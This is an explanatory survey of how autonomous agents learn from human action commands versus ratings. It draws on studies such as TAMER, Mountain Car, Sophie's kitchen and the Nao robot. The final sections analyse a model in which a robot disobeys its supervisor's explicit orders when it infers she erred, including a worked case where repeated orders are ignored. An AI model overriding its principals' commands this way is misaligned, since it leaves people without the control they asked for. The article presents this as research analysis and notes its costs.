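# Direct action commands as feedback to autonomous systems, and how they differ from ratings

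## What an action command is and how it differs from a rating

A person supervising a robot, vehicle or software agent can steer it with two basic kinds of signal. An action command names the action the system should take. A rating, which researchers usually call evaluative feedback, expresses how good an action was without naming an alternative. Commands have a long history in artificial intelligence. In one of the field's first papers, John McCarthy described an "Advice Taker" that could learn by being told, as Najar and Chetouani (2021) recount in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*. Ratings are more familiar today because of language models. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) describe simple judgements, especially choices between two outputs, as the dominant form of human feedback to those models.

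Suppose a supervisor is watching a hospital delivery robot on a screen as it reaches a junction where it can go left, right or straight on. If she says "go left" as it arrives, the command gives the robot an action, which it carries out immediately. If she says nothing until the robot has turned right and then says "bad", her rating rules out only one of the three options. The robot is already heading down the wrong corridor, and it still has to find out whether left or straight on would have been better.

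### The terms of reinforcement learning

Most research on both signals uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The learning system is called the agent. The state is the agent's situation at a given step, which for the robot includes its location, the direction it faces and what it carries. An action is something the agent can do in that state. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and often gives a probability for each action in each state. A robot with a poor policy might turn right at the junction seven times in ten. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number calculated by a function that a designer usually wrote in advance, such as plus ten for a delivery and minus one for every corridor travelled.

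A reward covers a single step. The value of a state, V, is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it keeps following its policy, with later rewards counting for less. The action value, Q, is the same total when the agent takes one particular action first:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′)

Here s is the state, a is the action, R(s, a) is the immediate reward, and Pr(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum runs over every state that could follow. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and the superscript π is the policy the agent follows afterwards.

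In an invented example, taking any corridor gives a reward of −1, γ is 0.9, and the corridors left, straight on and right end in places with values of 10, 6 and 2. Then left has an action value of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, straight on has 4.4 and right has 0.8. A robot that knew these action values would go left, but a new robot without help must estimate them by trying corridors and collecting rewards. This is slow and, as Najar and Chetouani point out, can lead to dangerous situations.

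The supervisor usually already has a fair idea of how the available actions rank. At a junction with three options, the most natural reading of "go left" is that left has the highest action value. "Bad", said after a right turn, means that right does not have the highest value, but it doesn't indicate which of the other two does.

### Five kinds of signal

| Signal | What the supervisor does | At the junction |
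|---|---|---|
| Command | Names the action the agent should take | Says "go left" as the robot arrives |
| Correction | Names or shows a replacement for an action the agent has taken or is about to take | Sees the robot begin to turn right and says "no, left" |
| Intervention (takeover) | Takes control for one or more steps | Steers the robot left with a joystick, then lets go |
| Demonstration | Performs the task so that the agent can learn from it | Drives the whole route from pharmacy to ward |
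| Rating | Expresses how good the behaviour was, without naming a better action | Says "bad" after the right turn |

A correction is a command that the supervisor gives in reaction to something the agent did or was about to do. Commands and ratings can both take several forms. People have instructed robots by speech, by gesture and through electrical signals from their muscles, and a rating may be a number on a scale, a yes or no, or a preference between two recorded runs.

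The signals differ in who controls the machine. During a joystick demonstration or a takeover, the supervisor's choice goes straight to the motors. A spoken command leaves the robot in control of its own actions, and Najar and Chetouani stress that it may still not comply. It therefore helps to distinguish the proposed action, which the agent's policy chose, from the executed action, which the machine carried out after any command. Obedience is the probability that the agent carries out a command as given. The boundary between commanding and demonstrating is less clear than it appears in the table, though, since steering a robot by joystick amounts to giving it a continuous stream of commands.

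### Two ways of drawing the lines

Najar and Chetouani first distinguish demonstrations, in which the supervisor performs the task, from advice, which is everything she can communicate without performing it. Some advice is general. A rule such as "if a corridor is blocked, return to the last junction" holds at any time, and she can supply it before the robot moves. The rest is contextual, such as "left", which means little without a junction.

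Contextual advice is either guidance, which concerns future actions, or feedback, which concerns past ones. In its narrowest sense, guidance suggests a limited set of actions ("left or straight on"). When it suggests only one action, Najar and Chetouani call it a contextual instruction, and the command in the robot example is of this kind. Feedback is evaluative if the supervisor only judges the past action, and corrective if she also gives the right one.

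The timing of a command affects which state it applies to. If someone says "left" before a turn, the command applies to the robot's current state. If they say it two seconds after the robot has turned right, they may mean the junction it just passed, and a robot that applies the word to its current state could turn left into an office.

Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers and sorted human feedback along nine dimensions. One is the person's intent, which may be to evaluate, instruct or describe, or may be absent, as with a grimace. Commands, corrections and demonstrations all count as instruction, so intent does not show whether the supervisor performs the task. None of the dimensions separates feedback about the past from feedback about the future. Metz and colleagues class a correction as relative, because it compares a better action with the one the agent took, and as concerning behaviour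 the person observed. They class a demonstration as absolute and as concerning behaviour the agent has not produced.

A command given in advance fits this scheme awkwardly. The table of established feedback types lists action advice as absolute, but the text uses the same term for recommending an alternative to an action the agent took, which is a correction.

The formal framework also turns every instruction into something close to a rating. It is designed for reward learning, in which a system estimates a reward function from human signals. It represents an instruction as a sequence of the human's actions with a score attached. The score is 1 if the designer assumes that the person chose optimally, and lower if the designer is less confident. "Go left" becomes a high score for an action the robot has not taken. This is a workable way to learn from a command, but the score doesn't record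 that somebody wanted the robot to turn left now. The older scheme is more useful for a supervisor who needs to control a machine as well as train it, because what her signal can still change depends on its timing and execution.

Terms in this literature vary in meaning, so readers have to check how each author uses them. Najar and Chetouani found demonstrations classed as advice in some papers, and "feedback" used for ratings in some and for corrections in others. Some authors reserve "command" for instructions that set an extended goal. Najar and Chetouani use "guidance" only for signals about future actions, whereas Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, apply it to a family of signals that includes ratings of past actions.

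### What a command can do

The competing labels share a textbook distinction between evaluative and instructive feedback. Purely evaluative feedback depends entirely on the action the agent took and indicates how good that action was, but not whether it was the best or the worst one available. Purely instructive feedback indicates the correct action, regardless of what the agent did.

If a robot should turn left at a junction, the command "left" is correct whether the robot turned right, went straight on or stood still. It receives the rating "bad" for turning right only if it turns right. An agent that learns from ratings therefore has to explore. An agent that receives correct actions can use supervised learning, which fits a model to examples labelled with the correct answer. Corrections combine the two kinds of feedback, because the supervisor responds to the agent's mistake but supplies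 the correct action.

A command can do three separate things: determine the agent's next action, provide a training example (such as a junction paired with "left"), and imply that the agent's own choice was wrong. A rating only indicates whether the agent's choice was good or bad, and it changes later behaviour only through learning.

Real systems often use one of these functions without the others. In what Najar and Chetouani call decision biasing, the agent follows the suggestion but does not record it as correct. It learns from the reward that follows, just as if it had picked the left corridor by chance. Conversely, a supervisor who reviews a recording of yesterday's run and marks "left" at the junction supplies a training example and a criticism without making the agent move.

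In other designs, such as the one in *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks*, a person's suggestion can change the robot's next action and also trains a lasting model of which action the person would most likely suggest or approve in each state. The design includes this model because people give input rarely and may not repeat it when the robot returns to the same state.

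The implied criticism is the least dependable of the three. If the robot was about to go left anyway, "go left" contains no criticism. A supervisor who speaks early may not know what the robot would have done, so the robot (or its designer) has to compare the command with the robot's proposed action before treating the command as criticism.

A veto, by contrast, rejects a proposed action and prevents it, but doesn't specify a replacement. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes a method by Saunders and colleagues in which a person watches an agent during training and blocks catastrophic actions. The paper classes such a block as strong negative feedback. A takeover can reject, prevent and replace an action at once, because the supervisor stops the agent's action and performs another in its place.

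### Low-level and high-level commands

A low-level command, such as "Turn 10 degrees left", specifies only the next action. A high-level command, such as "Go to the kitchen", sets a goal and leaves the agent to choose the sequence of actions. In reinforcement learning, a behaviour that extends over several actions is called an option. The level of a command depends on the actions the machine can choose from as well as on the wording. "Go left" is a single action for a robot that chooses between corridors, but a goal requiring many actions for one whose policy sets the speed of each wheel.

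The level of a command also affects what the agent should conclude about its mistake. A robot driving smoothly to the ward when it should be going to the kitchen has the wrong goal. A series of small steering commands might get it to the kitchen today, but would be a poor lesson, since its steering was fine. Le and colleagues built a training method around this difference in 2018, and Zhang and colleagues summarise it in their 2019 survey. The agent picks a goal, then picks actions to reach it. The trainer approves if both are right, supplies the correct goal if the goal is wrong, and supplies a correct low-level action if only the action is wrong. One version learned its goals from the trainer and its low-level actions by trial and error. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are very rare, it needed substantially less data than conventional imitation learning.

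### TAMER, a method that uses ratings alone

In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a trainer watches the agent and sends positive or negative signals, by button or by voice, but no commands. The agent treats each signal as a sample of a function H(s, a), the score this trainer would give to action a in state s. It fits a model of that function, Ĥ, by supervised learning, and in the basic version it always takes the action with the highest predicted score. It uses no reward from the environment, and it does not add up future scores the way the formula for Q adds up future rewards. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, justify this by arguing that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects when she judges it. That makes Ĥ closer to an action value than to a reward. The agent updates its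 model only on a non-zero signal, because a silent trainer may be satisfied or may have stopped paying attention.

The robot explores when the trainer disapproves of its actions. Suppose its model initially predicts a slightly higher score for the right-hand corridor than for the others. A rating of "bad" lowers that prediction, and the robot tries another corridor once that corridor's predicted score is higher. A trainer who wants the robot to go left cannot tell it to, so she has to rate the alternatives as bad until left has the highest predicted score.

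This indirect procedure worked well on the tasks of its time. In the Tetris experiments in *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), the agent learned to clear more than 50 lines on average by its third game, an order of magnitude faster than the best autonomous learners of the time. Warnell and colleagues extended the method to deep neural networks in 2018 and had the trainers perform the task too. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trained agent did better than its trainers. Judging a performance can take less skill than producing one, and Knox and Stone add that a trainer sometimes knows that the agent did badly but cannot tell why. She can still give a rating then, but she would struggle to name a better action.

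## How much each signal tells the learner, and how well people give it

A command tells the agent more than a rating does, by an amount that depends on how many actions there are, how often the supervisor is right and how much the agent already knows. Information theory measures this difference in bits, where one bit is the information that settles a question with two equally likely answers.

### A robot facing ten doors

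Suppose the hospital robot enters a hall with ten doors. One leads to the ward, and the robot has no idea which. Identifying one of ten equally likely doors takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.32 bits, and a supervisor who knows the right door supplies all of that at once by naming it.

If she can only rate, the robot has to try a door first. One time in ten it picks the right one, she says "good", and the search is over. The other nine times she says "bad", which eliminates one door and leaves nine. The average information in her answer is the binary entropy of x, the probability that she says "good":

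h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

For x = 0.1 this comes to 0.47 bits, about a seventh of what the command carries. A robot that never retries a rejected door is equally likely to reach the right one on any try from the first to the tenth, so it needs 5.5 tries on average. This is fewer than the seven that dividing 3.32 by 0.47 would suggest, because ratings become more informative as the doors run out. When two doors are left, a single rating identifies the right one and carries a full bit.

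Supervisors also make mistakes. Suppose a command is right with probability p, and a mistaken command is equally likely to name any of the other n − 1 actions. Then it carries

I(command) = log₂ n − h(p) − (1 − p) log₂(n − 1)

The subtracted terms are the doubt about whether the command is right and, if it isn't, about which of the other actions is. For a rating of a random try that is correct with probability r, the formula is

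I(rating) = h(g) − h(r), where g = r/n + (1 − r)(n − 1)/n

Here g is the overall chance of hearing "good". With ten doors and a supervisor who is right 80% of the time, a command carries 1.97 bits and a rating carries 0.10. The supervisor's errors reduce the command's information by about 40% and the rating's by nearly 80%.

Mistakes harm ratings more because a random door is usually wrong, so most of the praise is mistaken. In 100 random tries, the robot opens the right door 10 times, and she says "good" to 8 of those. It opens a wrong door 90 times, and she says "good" to 18 of those. A door she praises is therefore right in only 8 of 26 cases, or 31%, whereas a door she names is right 80% of the time.

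Commands can be wrong most of the time and still give the learner as much information as ratings. A command that is right about 41% of the time is as informative as a perfect rating of a random try, and one that is right about 23% of the time is as informative as a rating that is right 80% of the time.

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler count. They assign log₂(n) bits to a command that picks one of n actions and one bit to a yes-or-no rating. Such a rating carries less than one bit unless "good" and "bad" are equally likely, so the simpler count overstates the information in ratings given to a beginner, which are mostly "bad".

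### What changes as the agent improves

After some training, the robot has a favourite door. Let q be the probability that the favourite is right, and let the other doors be equally likely. A perfect rating of the favourite carries h(q) bits, while a perfect command carries h(q) + (1 − q) log₂(n − 1) bits. The difference is the probability that the favourite is wrong, multiplied by the information needed to choose among the other doors.

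| Chance that the favourite door is right | Perfect command | Perfect rating of the favourite | How often a command must be right to match that rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.32 bits | 0.47 bits | 41% |
| 50% | 2.58 bits | 1.00 bit | 66% |
| 90% | 0.79 bits | 0.47 bits | 87% |

A rating is most useful when the robot is 50% sure of its choice. A command becomes less useful as the robot improves, because a robot that is usually right seldom needs to be told the answer. The last column matters most to a supervisor who makes mistakes. If she names the right door 80% of the time but can always tell whether a given door is right, she should use commands when the robot is a beginner and ratings when it is an expert.

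The advantage of commands over ratings also grows with the number of actions. With only two actions, rating one as bad shows that the other is correct, so a perfect command and a perfect rating carry the same information. With a thousand, a perfect command carries 9.97 bits, while a perfect rating of a randomly chosen action carries about 0.01.

Bits leave out the immediate benefit of a command, which is that the robot goes through the right door now.

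### Knowing the answer and recognising it

A person has to know the right action in advance to command it, but can rate an action by recognising afterwards whether it was right. A visitor who has never been in the hospital cannot say which door leads to the ward, but once the robot has opened a door, she can read the sign and tell whether it chose correctly. Her ratings would be perfect, but her commands would be guesses that are right one time in ten, which by the formula carry no information.

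Bignold and colleagues also argue that recommending an action takes a better understanding of the environment and more of the adviser's time than rating one, and that both demands grow with the size of the environment and the number of actions. But a supervisor who can tell when she knows the answer can use both signals in the same session, naming the door in the halls she knows and rating the robot's choices in the others.

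Experiments that compare the two signals usually remove this difficulty by using simple tasks, and the researchers often explain the solution to participants beforehand. These studies therefore measure how well people communicate an answer they already know.

### How accurately people command and rate

Bignold and colleagues ran their own experiment of this kind using Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to swing back and forth in a valley until it is fast enough to climb out. Twenty university students with no machine learning experience took part, ten for each signal, after a five-minute introduction that included the best strategy. The raters pressed one key to approve of the car's last action, which added 1 to its reward, or another to disapprove, which subtracted 1. The commanders pressed a key for left or right, and the car took that action. Everyone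 had half a second per step, could do nothing, and stopped when they thought the car had learned or when they had had enough.

The commands were almost twice as accurate as the ratings, and accuracy varied much less among the people giving commands than among those giving ratings. The difference is very large for groups of ten (t = 14.58). Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the ratings cannot have been right much more than half the time. A yes-or-no rating that is right half the time gives the learner no information if its errors fall evenly on good and bad actions.

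These students knew how to drive the car, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Bignold and colleagues suspect delay. According to *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), a trainer's signal typically arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event it concerns. With half-second steps, many signals would land one step late. A late "left" is usually still correct in Mountain Car because the best direction stays the same for many steps, but a late "good" may praise the wrong action, since it attaches to whatever the car did next and an untrained car picks its actions more or less at random.

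The errors fit this account. Mistaken commands clustered in the middle of the valley, where the best direction changes, while mistaken ratings were scattered everywhere. The commanders' lead therefore came partly from the task, since a late "left" at a junction can be as wrong as a late rating.

The commanders also gave advice on more than twice as many steps as the raters (p = 0.037). They advised on almost twice the share of the steps available to them, although that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.11). The paper's abstract describes the commanders as willing to help for longer, but this refers to the number of steps, not minutes. Participants gave little advice overall, averaging 9.15 steps across both groups, or fewer than 200 signals in the whole experiment.

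The questionnaires add little. Commanders thought their advice was more accurate and the car followed it better than the other group did, and both groups were about equally content with the time they had spent. The paper sets its significance threshold for these comparisons at p = 0.1146, exactly the p-value it obtained for how well the car followed advice, so that difference is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

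The study did not examine whether the more accurate signal also produced a better driver. On that question, Bignold and colleagues rely on an earlier simulation by Griffith and colleagues, which they describe as a comparison between recommended actions and ratings. Other researchers who have used Griffith's method describe its input as positive and negative critique, so the simulation is doubtful evidence for commands. Kircher's master's thesis, *Learning from Human Feedback* (2019), provides more direct evidence. It tested several combinations of learning algorithms with simulated and real teachers, on tasks that included Mountain Car and a spacecraft-landing game. In most of the experiments with real people, advising actions worked better than rating them.

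### People try to command through the rating channel

People who can give only ratings often use them to guide what the system does next. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that people used the reward signal to steer the next action as well as to judge the last one. A companion paper with the same main title, by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, describes the experiment in more detail.

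Eighteen people taught Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake in a kitchen with about 10,000 states and two to seven available actions in each. Participants were told that they could not give Sophie commands. They could drag the mouse to send a positive or negative message, and click on an object to mark the message as being about it. Sophie's learning algorithm ignored the object and treated every message as an ordinary reward.

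Under the instructions, messages about objects should have concerned the object Sophie had just used, but for eight participants, fewer than half did. The researchers also looked for praise of an empty bowl or baking tray on the shelf while Sophie faced the shelf. Sophie has not yet done anything with the object that deserves praise, so the message can only mean "use this next". Fifteen of the 18 participants gave such praise. In interviews, some confirmed that they had meant to point out the next object, while others had never understood what the object messages were for. Many stopped sending them during the session because they seemed to have no effect.

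A learner that treats feedback about its next action as a rating of its last one learns the wrong thing. If the hospital robot's supervisor says "good" because the robot is about to turn left, the robot applies the praise to whatever it did just before, which may have been bumping into a trolley.

Participants also gave more positive ratings than negative ones. In Sophie's kitchen, 69.8% of all rewards were positive, and most people showed this bias in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly. Bignold and colleagues found a similar figure, 66%, among their raters. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people were trying to encourage the robot, or that they stopped criticising it because it never visibly reacted to criticism. In either case, "good" becomes less informative, since it partly reflects how the teacher chooses to treat the robot. Bignold and colleagues note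 that nobody had tested for an equivalent bias in commands. It's hard to see what form one would take, since "left" has no more encouraging alternative.

Thomaz and Breazeal responded by letting teachers guide the simulated robot, and in a second user study they reported significant improvements on several measures of learning. Suay (2016), in a doctoral thesis that builds on their work, explains that the teacher clicks on an object and the robot then chooses only among actions that involve it. Suay cites average reductions in training trials of 30% for expert teachers and 49% for non-experts.

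### Guidance on a real robot

Suay moved the method from the simulated kitchen to a Nao, a small humanoid robot that sat at a table and learned to sort magnetic objects into two cups. All of its reward came from the teacher. The robot had eleven actions, and the teacher could click one of five regions to limit its next choice to between two and five of them. If all eleven actions are equally likely to be right, a click gives between 1.14 bits (five actions left) and 2.46 bits (two left), less than the 3.46 bits from a command that names one action. Suay never let a click reduce the choice to a single action, arguing that this would end the robot's exploration and leave it no better than its teacher.

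The experiment compared ratings alone with ratings plus guidance. It used first a simple description of the objects, with 360 possible states, and then a more detailed one, with 6,480. The results are averages of three trials.

| | 360 states, ratings only | 360 states, with guidance | 6,480 states, ratings only | 6,480 states, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 18 min | 14 min | 55 min | 31 min |
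| Robot actions | 135 | 82 | 367 | 201 |
| States visited | 22 | 11 | 69 | 43 |
| Guidance messages | 0 | 44 | 0 | 114 |

Guidance cut training time by 22% in the small version and 44% in the large one. The reduction in actions rose only from 39% to 45%, and the reduction in states visited fell from almost half to 38%. Suay's conclusion that guidance helps more as the number of states grows fits the reductions in training time but not those in states visited.

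The evidence is thin either way, because Suay was the only teacher, had already done many practice runs, and had only two sizes to compare. The larger version was also less predictable, because a slightly different placement of an object could change its description. The table does show that each guidance message saved between one and one and a half robot actions. An action in the large version took almost ten seconds, so a click took little effort for the time it saved.

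Guidance also changed the ratings. The same person applied the same rules throughout, but his rewards added up to a positive total with guidance and a negative total without it, because the guided robot made fewer mistakes for him to punish.

In a second study in the thesis, 31 non-experts taught the Nao to catch small toy bugs that crawled around on a table, spending ten minutes with each of three methods. The first was the combination of ratings and guidance, in which a teacher could not order a specific action. In the second, people physically moved the robot through the task. In the third, Confidence-Based Autonomy, the robot requested help when its confidence was low, and the person selected its next action or corrected its last one. Participants got the best performance with Confidence-Based Autonomy. This result supports naming actions, but the robot's requests for help and the differences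 between the methods' learning algorithms may also have contributed.

### What it is like to give each signal

People may put up with a slow learner if teaching it is pleasant, or abandon a fast one that annoys them. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2019) asked 24 people to train two agents by voice in a simple game. Each agent had to find an injured person and carry him to an exit without entering a radioactive area. One agent took advice in four words: "up", "down", "left" and "right". The other took critique in any words the person chose, and software sorted the critique into positive and negative. Half the participants started with each agent.

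Participants found the advice agent less frustrating than the critique agent (p = 0.005), more intelligent, quicker to respond and clearer in how it used what they said. They also spent less time training it, and it earned more reward. The number of instructions they gave did not differ significantly between the two agents.

*The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning* (Feigh and Krening, 2018) lists the reasons participants gave. One wrote of the critique agent, "I felt powerless to direct future actions", and mentioned watching it jump into the radioactive pit. Another did not understand how the agent would use the input, and a third wanted to say something more complex than "good" or "bad".

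However, the two agents differed in their algorithms as well as their signals. The advice agent used Krening and Feigh's own algorithm, which follows an instruction for several steps and follows it again when the agent returns to the same place. The critique agent used an older algorithm that treats each judgement as evidence about which action is right.

A simulation in the same paper shows how much this may matter. A simulated teacher used the same list of best moves for both agents, telling one the listed move as advice and giving the other critique, with praise when its move matched the list. The advice agent learned faster with input on 20% of steps than the critique agent did with input on 98%. Yet at the start the critique agent was receiving about twice as much information per step, since with four directions a perfect command carries 2 bits and a perfect rating of a random move carries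 0.81. Much of the gap must therefore come from how the algorithms used the signals, including the fact that advice changes the agent's next move.

In a follow-up study, Feigh and Krening kept the signal constant and had another 24 people train four agents with spoken directions. One agent followed each direction for a single step, one followed it for five steps, one followed it with a certain probability, and one waited two seconds before obeying. People found the five-step agent the least frustrating and the delayed agent the most. They also rated the delayed agent worst for transparency and intelligence, though it obeyed the same four words as the others. People like commands much less when the agent carries them out late or unreliably, so part of what they liked in the first study was prompt obedience.

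### Ratings depend on what the agent did before

Most methods that learn from ratings, including TAMER, assume that an action in a given state deserves a fixed score. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption with crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones.

The dog's behaviour was scripted. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path. Every participant watched three runs and rated each step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The groups differed only in whether the dog was bad, alright or good in the first two runs. In the third run, every group saw an alright dog.

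The first step of the third run was the same action in the same place for everyone. People who had previously seen a bad dog saw the step as progress and praised it, with an average rating of 9.8. Those who had seen an alright dog or a good one punished it, with averages of −18.3 and −10.8 respectively. The first group differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ from each other.

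MacGlashan and colleagues propose that ratings resemble the advantage function, the value of an action minus the value of the agent's current policy:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

The earlier corridor example shows how the sign of the advantage can flip. Left, straight on and right had action values of 8, 4.4 and 0.8. A robot that performs poorly, choosing them with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%, has an average value of 2.24 at the junction, so going straight on has an advantage of 2.16 and deserves praise. Once the robot goes left 80% of the time and splits the rest equally, its average is 6.92. Going straight on now has an advantage of −2.52, even though the corridor's length hasn't changed.

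The same formula implies that praise should fade as the learner improves. When the policy is optimal, no action has a positive advantage, so even perfect behaviour earns zero. A learner that expects a fixed score would take the fading praise as a sign that its behaviour had got worse. MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm, COACH, that avoids this by treating the rating as an estimate of the advantage and adjusting the policy directly. They used it to train five behaviours on a wheeled robot.

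The dog experiment supports the general claim better than it supports the formula. A dog that always takes the same detour is doing what its policy prescribes, so the step has an advantage of zero, but people in that group gave it the lowest average rating. They seem to have been comparing it with the best path as well as with its own habits, or perhaps they were losing patience with a dog that wasn't improving. People also don't always reduce their ratings over time. MacGlashan and colleagues cite several studies in which they did, but in Sophie's kitchen, where participants had noticed that their messages were working, the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training.

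This problem affects commands less, because "left" means the same thing whatever the supervisor had come to expect. The agent's policy can still affect commands in two ways.

The supervisor may adapt her commands to the robot's weaknesses. If she knows that it tends to get stuck in the short corridor, she will send it down the long one. That is good advice for now, but if the robot stores the long corridor as the best route, it will keep taking the detour after it has learned to handle the short one. In the formula's terms, she picks the action with the highest value under the robot's current policy, which may not be the best action for a competent robot.

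The policy also affects when she gives commands. After the first 20 actions, Suay's teacher gave guidance only when the robot had made a mistake, and for the next five actions. A record of such commands over-represents the situations that the robot handled badly, and its gaps are as ambiguous as a TAMER trainer's silence. MacGlashan and colleagues tested only ratings, so we can only infer from their result how strongly commands shift with the agent's behaviour.

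### Larger tasks and simulated teachers

All these experiments used short lists of separate actions, but real machines often have a continuous range. The information in a steering command, for example, depends on how precisely the angle is specified. To the nearest ten degrees of a full circle, there are 36 options and a command carries 5.2 bits; to the nearest degree, there are 360 options and it carries 8.5 bits. People cannot judge angles that finely, so beyond some point the extra bits are noise. Actions are also no longer simply right or wrong, since a command that is one degree off is nearly as good as a perfect one. With so many options, eliminating wrong ones through ratings becomes impractical unless the agent can generalise from one angle to its neighbours.

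Feigh and Krening also describe their game as a static world, fully visible to the trainer, in which people usually knew the best solution. A supervisor who watches a delivery robot through its camera sees less, so she is less likely to know the right action in advance. Her ability to recognise a bad outcome may suffer less, which would strengthen the case for ratings over commands.

Simulated teachers avoid the expense of recruiting people but behave differently from them. The one in Krening and Feigh's simulations gave advice at random moments. When it advised on 20% of steps and the agent followed each instruction for five steps, the agent spent long stretches walking into walls because the teacher couldn't detect when advice was needed. The researchers point out that a person would have corrected the agent at once. People tend to save their commands for the moments that matter, so a simulation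 that gives them at random will underestimate the value of each command.

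## Working out what a command means

An agent can read a command as the action to carry out, or as evidence of what the supervisor wants. The two readings usually lead to the same behaviour and differ only when a command is surprising. Suppose nine in ten batches of parcels from the hospital pharmacy go left, to the surgical ward, and the supervisor tells the robot "right", towards maternity. A robot that takes the command literally turns right, while one that treats it as evidence has to weigh the chance that this batch is for maternity against the chance that the supervisor made a mistake.

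As early as 1970, a software package called "Do What I Mean" corrected programmers' mistakes by guessing their intent. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) presents a mathematical model for comparing robots that follow commands literally with robots that act on what they infer the person wants.

### The noisily rational supervisor

In the model, the supervisor orders an action at each step, and the robot then chooses which action to execute. The two share a reward function, in which the reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features, θ·φ(s, a). Here φ lists features such as the length of a corridor or how crowded it is, and θ holds their weights. The supervisor knows θ, but the robot learns about it only from her orders. Milli and colleagues mostly analyse a simplified version in which the robot's actions do not affect the next situation, so the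 action value Q is just the immediate reward.

The supervisor sometimes orders the wrong action, but she makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones:

P(order o | s, θ) = exp(Q(s, o; θ)/β) / Σ exp(Q(s, a; θ)/β)

The sum runs over all the available actions, and β sets how erratic she is. In the earlier corridor example, left, straight on and right had action values of 8, 4.4 and 0.8. With β = 2, she orders left 84% of the time, straight on 14% and right 2%. With β = 10, the figures are 46%, 32% and 22%. As β approaches zero, she always orders the best action, and as it grows, her orders become random. Researchers call such a person noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational.

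Milli and colleagues weigh the robot's obedience against its autonomy advantage, Δ, which is the reward it can expect beyond what it would get by following the order:

Δ = E[R(s, robot's action) − R(s, order)]

Every step on which the robot obeys contributes zero to Δ, so a robot can gain an advantage only by disobeying sometimes.

The best possible robot starts with a prior, a probability for each possible θ, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every order. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward. Because the ordered action is always one of its options, it disobeys only when another action has a higher expected reward. If its prior and its model of the supervisor are right, it therefore does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys.

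Always obeying is optimal only if the supervisor is perfectly rational. In that case, her latest order is the best action under every θ consistent with her orders so far, so the robot gains nothing by disobeying. If she makes mistakes, a learning robot eventually knows θ well enough to recognise them, and from then on it obeys only her optimal orders, because obeying the others would reduce its reward. The robot can gain more by disobeying an erratic supervisor, but it also learns θ more slowly from her because her orders are weaker evidence.

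### Two wards and a surprising order

In the pharmacy example, suppose all the parcels in a batch go to the same ward, and the robot carries one parcel per trip. The prior probability is 0.9 for surgery and 0.1 for maternity. The reward is 1 for a trip to the right ward and 0 for a trip to the wrong one, but the robot never sees the reward. With β = 1, the supervisor names the right ward with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%, and the wrong one with probability 27%.

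Each order of "right" therefore multiplies the odds of maternity by e, about 2.72. The odds start at 1 to 9, so one order raises them to 0.30, a probability of 0.23.

| Orders of "right" in a row | Probability that the batch is for maternity | Robot with the prior | Maximum-likelihood robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | | |
| 1 | 0.23 | Goes left | Goes right |
| 2 | 0.45 | Goes left | Goes right |
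| 3 | 0.69 | Goes right | Goes right |

The maximum-likelihood robot ignores the prior and picks the goal that makes the orders most probable, so it complies at once.

On the first trip, the robot with the prior goes left whatever it is told. It earns 0.9 on average, against 0.73 for a robot that obeys, so its autonomy advantage is 0.17. That advantage is an average over batches, however. A supervisor whose batch is for maternity gets nothing from the first trip, where an obedient robot would have earned her 0.73 on average. Because she sometimes makes mistakes, she has to give about six and a half orders on average before the robot first turns right. The theorem guarantees a gain only on average across the supervisors the prior describes, and those with unusual wishes do worse with this robot than with an obedient one.

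The delay also depends on how erratic the robot assumes she is. It needs five orders in a row before it complies if it assumes β = 2, but only one if it assumes β = 0.4. The maximum-likelihood robot is unaffected, because a wrong β rescales its estimate of θ without changing which action is best under that estimate. Milli and colleagues prove that this holds in general and consider it an advantage of the simpler method.

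They also prove that if any robot acting on an estimate of θ would follow the first order, the maximum-likelihood robot would too. (With continuous weights, the method needs a limit on how large they can get.) No such robot would follow an order that no θ could make optimal. Suppose a robot can drive slowly, at medium speed or fast, and its model contains only a weight on speed. Fast is best if the weight is positive and slow is best if it is negative, so the robot will never follow an order to drive at medium speed.

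### When repeated orders are not independent evidence

The figures of 0.23, 0.45 and 0.69 assume that each order is an independent draw from the same distribution, so her chance of a slip on the third trip does not depend on what she said on the first two. This assumption is reasonable if the supervisor occasionally presses the wrong key. But if she has misread the label on the batch, she will say "right" every time for the same reason. Her second and third orders then add no evidence, and the probability should stay at 0.23.

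Even a modest chance that she is repeating a single decision matters a great deal. Suppose she is equally likely to decide once and repeat herself or to decide afresh each time. Three orders in a row then raise the probability of maternity only to 0.30, and more orders never raise it further, so the robot would keep going left however often she insisted.

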